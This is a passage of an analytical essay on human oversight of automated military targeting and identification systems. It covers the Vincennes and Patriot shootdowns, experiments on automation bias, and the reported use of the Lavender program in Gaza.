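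Because the tapes and the testimony differed so much, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The petty officer believed that an F-14 was attacking and may have fitted what he saw to that belief. Arkin later hoped that machines would be free of this "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer had mixed up the figures for distance and height on his display, or had read out distances that others heard as heights. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and the tapes could not show which explanation was right.

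Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. Crowe said Rogers would have had to treat the plane as hostile even if nobody had called it an F-14, because it had left a military airfield, was flying towards a ship in combat and did not answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe told reporters Rogers never received clear evidence that the plane had not come to join the fight.

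That meant the crew would presume the airliner hostile unless they had evidence that it was not. The task force's standing guidance had the same effect, because crews following it labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered a correction. In James Reason's terms, the misreported altitude was an active failure and the labelling rule was a latent condition. If Crowe was right, the rule contributed more to the shootdown than the altitude error did.

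Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct. US Department of Defense papers show that Crist had administratively censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn after Crowe argued that the letter, though meant to be private, was unlikely to stay so amid the publicity. President Reagan had called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened (Reagan Library, 1988). The investigation was hardly independent, since Fogarty worked for the command whose task force had approved the shot. But it had the tapes, which did not depend on witnesses' memories. Without them, the official account might well have continued to describe a diving fighter.

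### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado approached, returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for such a missile, so the crew fired, killing both airmen.

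Patriot displayed the wrong symbol because it classified tracks by comparing them with criteria in its software, and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a jet. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that these broad criteria had contributed to the accident, along with the failure of the Tornado's IFF and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the IFF equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the crew to work normally. The IFF check, the only one that could have contradicted the computer, therefore got no reply, just as it would have from a missile.

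FlightGlobal added that the battery was in "autonomous mode". This meant that the battery was working on its own, without its full communications equipment, not that the launcher chose its own targets. As a result, it had little access to others' information about what was in the sky. A press report preserved by the AI Incident Database (2004) described the crew as inexperienced.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists firing doctrine and crew training among the board's contributory factors.

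Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. It found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but also questioned the rules themselves. The board took a year, partly because British systems could not easily use the format of the Americans' technical data, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. Fogarty had the Vincennes tapes flown to a Navy laboratory at once and finished his investigation in under four weeks.

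On 2 April another battery's system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and an advisory panel called the system a "substantial success".

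That panel was a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. Its full report is classified, but it issued a summary. SpaceNews reports that the task force thought the Patriots had been given too much autonomy and wanted their crews more involved in choosing targets. The task force also criticised the poor performance of combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The Army already knew of these problems. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was still puzzled why nobody had found the resolve for a "robust fix".

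### Supervising a system that is usually right

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his account, attributes the 2003 shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

The crew's job was what psychologists call supervisory control. The computer tracks, classifies and recommends, or even fires, while the operator watches and steps in if it goes wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) makes the central point that people do this badly. They have to stay alert through long stretches when they aren't needed, then recognise within seconds that the machine is wrong. Hawley thinks that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever role its manual gives the operator.

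Experience on the job does not help much, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 40 batteries track friendly aircraft a million times in total over a campaign, and the system mistakes one in 100,000 of these tracks for a missile. That produces ten false alarms. If the enemy fires nine missiles and the system recognises them all, slightly more than half of the 19 missile alarms are false. Yet the system has classified 99.999 per cent of friendly tracks correctly, and at least 30 of the 40 crews have not had a single false alarm. Those crews' experience gives them every reason to trust the missile symbol, even though it is wrong about half the time.

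Urging such crews to be vigilant is unlikely to achieve much. Besides the automation bias that laboratory research describes, a Patriot crew has another reason to believe an alarm for an anti-radiation missile, because such a missile would be aimed at the crew's own radar. To do better than firing at every alarm or ignoring every one, the crew needs information that distinguishes false alarms from real ones, such as a working IFF reply, another radar's track or a schedule of returning aircraft.

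Training can supply part of this. A crew that has seen dozens of false missiles in a simulator has some idea of what one looks like. But a real battery may go through a whole war without a false alarm, so a simulator that produces one every hour can also teach crews to doubt the system too much. The right number of false alarms to include depends on how often the system is wrong in war, which an army may not know until it has shot down an aircraft by mistake.

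### Trusting the machine or the operator

Advocates of automation can cite Fogarty, who wrote that if Rogers had relied solely on data from his ship's Aegis combat system, he "might not have engaged" the airliner. The system's altitude, speed and transponder code readings were correct throughout.

People, not Aegis, were making the decisions. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that its sensors gave no clear sign that Flight 655 was not an F-14. As in Kabul, a machine firing by itself would have applied a rule set by people, probably the same people who wrote the task force's guidance. If the rule had been to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, the machine would have destroyed Flight 655 even with perfect data. Requiring the aircraft to be descending as well would have spared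 Flight 655, but also an attacker flying level. The equipment also contributed to the false identification. The operator's indicator did show a Mode II code, and he was wrong only about which aircraft had sent it.

The Patriot cases are also a weak argument for simply keeping a person in control. On the night of the Tornado's return, the crew was in control and decided to launch. They had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to decide, but almost no information except the machine's own classification. Gaube and colleagues would count this as responsibility without the means of exercising it. People on the Vincennes had much more control, more information and several colleagues to consult. Giving a Patriot crew a greater part in choosing targets, as the Defense Science Board wanted, could therefore bring it closer to the conditions in which the Vincennes crew failed.

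The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same plane. Its captain judged the plane no threat, for reasons that included its course relative to his ship, the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and what had happened on earlier occasions. An observer on board recalled people shouting that it was a commercial aircraft. A crew could therefore judge the plane correctly, but the comparison with the Vincennes is imperfect because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the plane was not flying towards it.

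Both crews treated silence as a sign of hostility, although an innocent pilot may be tuned to another frequency or have a dead transponder. In both cases, a safeguard outside the crew was also mostly nominal. The commander who approved the Vincennes' request had only the information the ship's crew reported to him, and the Patriot battery lacked the equipment to connect it properly with its headquarters. Changing how much of the decision was automated would not have fixed either problem.

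*Meaning-less Human Control*, an academic study of air defence operators, covers the two American cases and the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

### What the Navy and the Army changed

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of its large Aegis screens so that they could show altitude, and find a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft automatically. He wanted crews to train among simulated airliners, for example by firing at drones while other drones imitated commercial flights. He also asked for research on stress in ships' operations rooms. Crowe went further, urging a redesign of the displays to separate vital information from the rest. Carlucci approved the recommendations as his commanders had amended them and sent the report to the Navy for action, and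 the rules of engagement did not change.

It is difficult to judge whether these measures reduced mistakes, because error statistics are lacking here, as Bo found they are for targeting in general. The public evidence consists mainly of individual disasters.

On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also came close to hitting a second friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal's *US Navy Super Hornet shot down over Red Sea* reported that American forces had just been intercepting drones and cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. According to Mishra (2025), in *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman*, the Navy's investigation blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group, weak cohesion in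 the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship. Forceful backup means that colleagues speak up and insist when they think someone is making a mistake. It was also missing on the Vincennes, where a single officer raised the possibility of a commercial flight but did not insist. The reforms of 1988 evidently did not remove the problem, though one shootdown does not prove that they failed.

The Patriot record is even thinner. In 2005 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote that evaluating Patriot properly required simulators that load it with realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft. That addressed the right weakness, because a system can pass a test against a few incoming missiles without showing how it handles many friendly aircraft. The Army tested a later software version with its users from May 2012 to January 2013. Because the task force's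 full report is classified, outsiders cannot tell how often the software misclassified aircraft as missiles in 2003, so they have no baseline for measuring any improvement.

### Misidentifications in the 2026 Iran war

On 1 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake, which at first suggested a missile battery like those of 2003. But sources familiar with the first incident reports told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets (The Daily Beast, *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*, 2026). SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle* says video of the damage fits smaller air-to-air missiles better than large ground-launched ones. An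 Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before the shootdown, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar picked up the approaching jets.

The three F-15E losses are well established as friendly fire. Kuwait took responsibility, and Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three that way. The cause is less clear. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reported that investigators were looking into whether the jets' IFF was working, whether the Kuwaitis knew their planned routes and whether the two forces could communicate. Identification and communications had also failed in the 2003 Tornado shootdown. However, if the account that a Kuwaiti pilot shot down the F-15Es is right, the incident need not have involved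 a ground crew or automatic classification like the Patriot's.

A possible second case is much less certain. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot was rescued. The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reported that investigators were considering friendly fire. Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, while an Iranian news agency credited the Iranian army.

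## Experiments on people checking a machine's advice

Investigators cannot rerun a shootdown with a different display or a better-trained crew, but experimenters can approximate this by giving many people the same task and varying the advice. Most military experiments of this kind look for automation bias. They mainly study people who act on a machine's wrong advice, rather than people who miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

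Some studies also look for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of human judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the Vincennes as an example in *What is Human in Judgment?*, saying that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. That overstates what Aegis did, since it could not identify aircraft types.

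### What a second check is worth

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them, or 10 per cent, are wrong. A reviewer who examines the evidence independently and misses 20 per cent of the errors approves 20 wrong targets, or 2 per cent of all proposals. A reviewer who defers to the system and misses 90 per cent of the errors approves 90 wrong targets, or 9 per cent. In both cases the armed force can truthfully say that a person approved every target.

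The share of cases in which the system's error remains after review is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the reviewer misses. A reviewer who misjudges 20 per cent of targets when working alone may miss far more than 20 per cent of the system's errors. One reason is that reviewers defer to the system. Another is that the reviewer and the system may find the same cases difficult, especially if both rely on the same blurred image or false report. Review helps only to the extent that the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's.

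The same applies to adding more people. A second reviewer who works independently and misses 20 per cent of the 20 remaining errors lets only four through, but one who reads the same folder and makes the same mistakes as the first lets through all 20.

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the 900 genuine targets turns down 180, and a commander may well complain about those before anyone discovers the 20 wrongful approvals. Experiments therefore need to measure both kinds of mistake, but few do.

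### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, some circling until a new target appeared, and an operator would have to choose one quickly. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to divert.

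The participants were 64 students at the University of Virginia who had trained for about 90 minutes and passed a quiz. Each student solved two problems on a paper mock-up of the operator's screen, which showed a table of the missiles that could reach the new target and the time left to decide on each. In one problem, the table also had circles shaded to show how well each missile suited the target, according to an algorithm. Half the students also received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

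The students decided faster with the circles, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, but their answers were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, although they had the information to reject it.

The test was small, with one aided decision per student. The students given the extra intelligence also had more to take in, which may have caused some of their mistakes. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that their test did not establish cause and effect.

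They nevertheless concluded that the computer in the next prototype should search for the missiles that had enough fuel and the right warhead, because that search follows fixed rules and would overwhelm a person. It should not rank the results, because the best choice might depend on something only the operator knew. They also cited an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the situation without recommending an action.

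### Friend or foe in nine countries

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology, wanted a larger and less American sample. Their 2023 preprint, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published as an article in 2024, reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

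In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random and each question had two possible answers, it contradicted the first answer only about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

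Participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. They estimated that someone at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice. That chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology.

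But this measure counts every change of answer, including from wrong to right, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean more bias. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is more informative. Among people who had done badly when practising, those with the least AI background corrected a mistake in about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

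The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little reason to reject advice from any source, so the results may apply less to trained aircraft spotters.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published in *Scientific Reports*, gave people a task they could do reasonably well alone. The first of two experiments used 135 students in a laboratory, and the second used 423 American adults online. Participants imagined operating an armed drone over 12 sites. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

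At each site, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but not that its advice was random.

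| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred as much to a projection as to a life-sized machine in the room. Online participants deferred in 68 to 69 per cent of disagreements with robots that talked back to them, and in 65 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. People deferred less when they were confident, when their first answer was right, and when they had first identified civilians and the robot identified enemies.

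These are the strongest results for automation bias in a decision to kill, but the participants' behaviour was more reasonable than it looks. They never found out whether an answer was right, and the online group rated the robot as considerably better at the task than themselves. Following it would have made sense if that rating had been correct. They could in principle have noticed that the robot disagreed with them too often for such a good adviser. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should agree with an independent adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time in about 68 per cent of cases, or roughly eight sites out of 12. The robot agreed at six, a difference few people would notice without keeping count.

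The experiments do not show whether people defer to machines more than to colleagues, because they included no human adviser for comparison. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their memory game does not resemble real target identification and that researchers should repeat the work with soldiers and police officers.

### Cadets and serving soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. According to Defense One (2026), they were less than half as likely to accept mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

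Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested or careful. Still, the result weakens the original survey's assumption that the public was a reasonable stand-in for people who identify aircraft for a living. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect the two groups to behave differently.

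The adviser was an algorithm that gave an identification, although Defense One describes it as a chatbot. A language model can also defend its answer and reply to objections, which might make it more persuasive or give a careful reviewer more chances to find its mistakes. The aircraft and drone experiments tested neither possibility.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. Its two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In what appears to be a researcher's account of the same work, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) says that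 participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The researchers found no automation bias, though they urge caution about a single study.

These findings are compatible with those from the robot experiments. Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people gave up their own judgement for worthless advice, while the Israeli experiments compared approvals of strikes recommended by different sources. Suppose soldiers approve 70 per cent of an officer's proposals and 60 per cent of a system's. They would trust the system less but might still approve most of its errors. The Israeli results count against the idea that soldiers accept a target simply because a computer proposed it, but we cannot infer from them what share of wrong targets a reviewer would catch.

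A reader of Schneier's blog also wondered whether the soldiers were more careful because they knew researchers were watching, given reports of very brief approvals in Gaza. This is a fair concern about any such experiment, and studying real approval records would be a better test.

People still seem to be swayed by an adviser after working with it for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice (49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians,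 and 28 of those 30 changed again.

This dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes were not errors. But they suggest that some of what researchers call automation bias is a readiness to take advice from anyone. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two advisers.

At the other extreme, people may ignore the machine. After an experiment with realistic battlefield simulations, the Australian Army Research Centre questioned the usual assumption that people always consider a decision-support system's data. A reviewer who ignores the system is independent of it, but the army gains nothing from the software.

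### Training, explanations and time to think

The West Point results are encouraging about training, but they do not show which training works. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI followed the algorithm most, which suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire. However, the survey compared different people and did not train any of them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends setting qualification standards for how well users understand a system. For a targeting cell, this would presumably mean knowing where its particular system fails, which a general course on AI cannot teach.

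In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between the system and the human officers, according to Carnegie, and the abstract says that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. Greater trust is an improvement only if people become better at telling good proposals from bad ones. In the example of 1,000 targets, an explanation might reduce the number of genuine targets that a reviewer wrongly rejects from 180 to 90. If it also made the wrong proposals more convincing, so that she missed 40 errors instead of 20, the process would look more efficient to the commander but would strike twice as many wrong targets.

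Making people decide before they see the advice is a popular remedy, but many participants in the aircraft, robot and cadet experiments did this and still abandoned their answers afterwards. These studies had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may still have helped somewhat. Suppose the independent reviewer in the example writes down her own judgement and correctly disputes 80 of the system's 100 errors. If she then gives way in 60 per cent of those disputes, roughly as often as Holbrook's participants did, she approves 48 of the errors she had caught. Including the 20 she missed, she approves 68 errors, or 6.8 per cent of all the proposals.

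The reviewer's first answer would be more useful if the reviewer could not replace it unnoticed. An armed force could keep both that answer and the machine's, and send every disagreement to a third person with access to other evidence. This would take longer, and it would work only if the third person did not know which answer had come from the machine.

Extra time alone may not help much either. Holbrook's participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, but by then the symbol had gone. Extra time is useful to someone who can request another image or telephone the unit on the ground. The nine-country survey cannot isolate the effect of time, because the rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible.

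There is some evidence that prompting people to reason more analytically reduces overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Zana Buçinca and others that found this effect in a task about planning healthy meals. Holbrook's group suggests trying similar measures for life-or-death decisions, such as requiring people to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They did not test either measure, and planning meals is very different from approving a strike.

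Withholding the recommendation, as in the Tomahawk solution, removes advice that people might defer to. But it also gives up the speed the recommendation provided, and speed is a large part of why armed forces want these systems. When the search takes most of the time, a reasonable compromise is to let the computer search and leave the final choice to the operator. This would be less useful for a system whose main product is a list of names.

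### From students at screens to trained crews

Trained crews know their targets better than the people in most of these experiments did, have practised, and may have colleagues and other sensors to consult. Since people in both the aircraft and robot studies deferred more when they were unsure of themselves, expertise should make crews more resistant to bad advice. The cadets' results also suggest this, although the cadets were still students answering a survey that took about 12 minutes.

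Other differences make the problem worse in practice. The advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong about half the time, but a system in service may be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. That fits the Patriot crews, who had learned to trust their system. A reviewer in a war may also have hundreds of decisions to make and a superior who wants more targets, and may not be told afterwards which approvals were wrong.

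It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 58 or 67 per cent from the robot experiments to a real targeting cell, or to conclude from the Israeli study that soldiers can be relied on to catch a system's errors. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether an effective intervention is available. All three conditions vary between systems and units.

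An armed force could measure for itself how often its reviewers catch a machine's errors. In exercises that match the pace of war and the information available in it, the force could insert proposals it knows to be wrong among the genuine ones and count how many of them the reviewers reject. With 100 planted errors, the difference between a reviewer who misses 20 and one who misses 90 would be obvious within a few days.

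## Lavender and human approval of targets in Gaza

In October 2023, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants. They found that the program had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt its output without examining each case, according to Abraham (2024) in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published that April by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call.

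The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The Israeli military disputes much of what they told him. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), a later summary of the evidence, notes that the error rate came from an internal assessment that no independent auditor had checked.

### How Lavender scored people

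According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then looked for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes how to build such a "target machine". It lists signs of a militant, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These signs may also fit displaced people, as in Bo's example of phone changes. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the grounds on which Lavender assigns suspicion, but cautioned that the system's precise inputs were not fully accessible.

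Officers decided how high a rating had to be before someone became a potential target. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names, but a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed constantly with the threshold. When no one on the list scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold. At times they also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the program then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers. Some of the program's errors therefore came from people using the term "Hamas operative" loosely.

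A separate program, Habsora, or the Gospel, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that in May 2021 "the machine" produced 100 targets in a day, compared with 50 a year in Gaza previously. These figures count proposed targets rather than strikes. Satellite images may show what people use a building for, but they seldom show whether a man belongs to an armed group. Misidentifying a man also puts whichever house he sleeps in at risk. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a marked man had entered his family's home.

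All three are decision-support systems, so the proposed bans on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published an explanation of both main tools in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) says the tools help analysts find relevant information and reduce the risk of error.

| | Abraham's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
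| What Lavender does | Rates residents and marks suspected militants | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
| What an analyst must check | That the target is male; no duty to examine the raw intelligence | Whether the person meets the legal definition of a target; an entry in the database is not enough |
| Who approves | An officer, in about 20 seconds by one account | An intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander then decides on the strike |
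| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks | A separate assessment for each strike |

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An officer under pressure can skip an independent examination that the procedure requires. The military also argues that intelligence staff see only the beginning of the process. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an Israeli military source lists the later stages, which include operational planning, legal review and a commander's decision. This is a fair reason not to treat one officer's 20 seconds as the whole review, but the later stages would catch a mistaken identity only if someone at those stages examined the evidence again.

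In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. He said his team set a threshold and people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the military had a scoring system, but not the figures of 37,000 names, 10 per cent or 20 seconds.

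### How an accurate system can mark many civilians

Suppose a program screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are combatants. It correctly marks 90 per cent of the combatants, or 27,000 people, and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 970,000, or 9,700 people. Of the 36,700 people it marks, 26 per cent are not combatants. Yet it has classified 98.7 per cent of the population correctly, and a commander who hears that figure could easily assume that only one or two in every hundred names on the list are wrong.

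The list contains many non-combatants because the base rate, the share of combatants among the people screened, is 3 per cent here. There are about 32 non-combatants for every combatant, so even a small error rate among non-combatants puts many of them on the list. If half the people screened were combatants, the same program would mark 450,000 combatants and 5,000 non-combatants, and about 1 per cent of the list would be wrong.

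The 10 per cent that Abraham reported is the share of Lavender's list that was wrong, rather than the share of non-combatants wrongly marked. Israeli staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the figure already reflects the base rate. On a list of 37,000, it would mean about 3,700 people. To match that rate, the hypothetical program would have to wrongly mark about 0.3 per cent of non-combatants instead of 1 per cent, which would be an impressive result for a classifier but would still put 3,000 non-combatants on its list.

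A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points. The staff's criterion for a correct identification is a more serious problem. According to Abraham, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", whereas the IDF's procedure requires membership of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or direct participation in hostilities. If they counted a civil defence worker as affiliated, they left that error out of the error rate.

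The result also applied only to the threshold in force at the time. If officers lowered the hypothetical program's threshold so that it found 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly marked 3 per cent of everyone else, the list would gain 1,500 combatants and 19,400 non-combatants. Non-combatants would make up about 93 per cent of the added names and slightly more than half of the new list. If B. is right that officers lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran short of targets, the true error rate at those times was probably above 10 per cent.

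### What a reviewer could check in 20 seconds

The officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each target said he used that time to check that the person was a man. If half of the 9,700 people wrongly marked in the example are women, this check removes 4,850 women and leaves 4,850 wrongly marked men, who make up 15 per cent of the remaining list.

A 20-second check would not catch the mistakes that Abraham's sources described. Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, men with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. To find these mistakes, an analyst would have to establish who has the phone now, perhaps by listening to recent calls or comparing the user's movements with what is known of the suspect. That takes far longer than 20 seconds and requires access to the raw intelligence.

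A longer check might have been feasible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer checks in 37 days. The delay would have been a military disadvantage, since some suspects would have moved or fought in the meantime. But the lack of time was at least partly a choice, because one of Abraham's sources defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant did not merit the manpower.

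B. gave a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is close to Heller's argument about emotion and error, and it deserves weight because B. used the system. But it also lacks a human benchmark, since Abraham reports no error rate for analysts working without Lavender. The old procedure, in which an officer cross-checked the evidence on each person, covered only a few dozen senior commanders.

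Orders probably explain such brief approvals better than automation bias does. Participants in the experiments on deference were free to reject the machine's advice, while Abraham's sources said that their superiors essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. This could also explain why Israeli personnel distrusted a similar system in a recent experiment while officers in the war reportedly approved Lavender's targets with little scrutiny. If orders are the main cause, teaching reviewers to be more sceptical would achieve little unless the army also changed those orders.

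### The rules on civilian deaths

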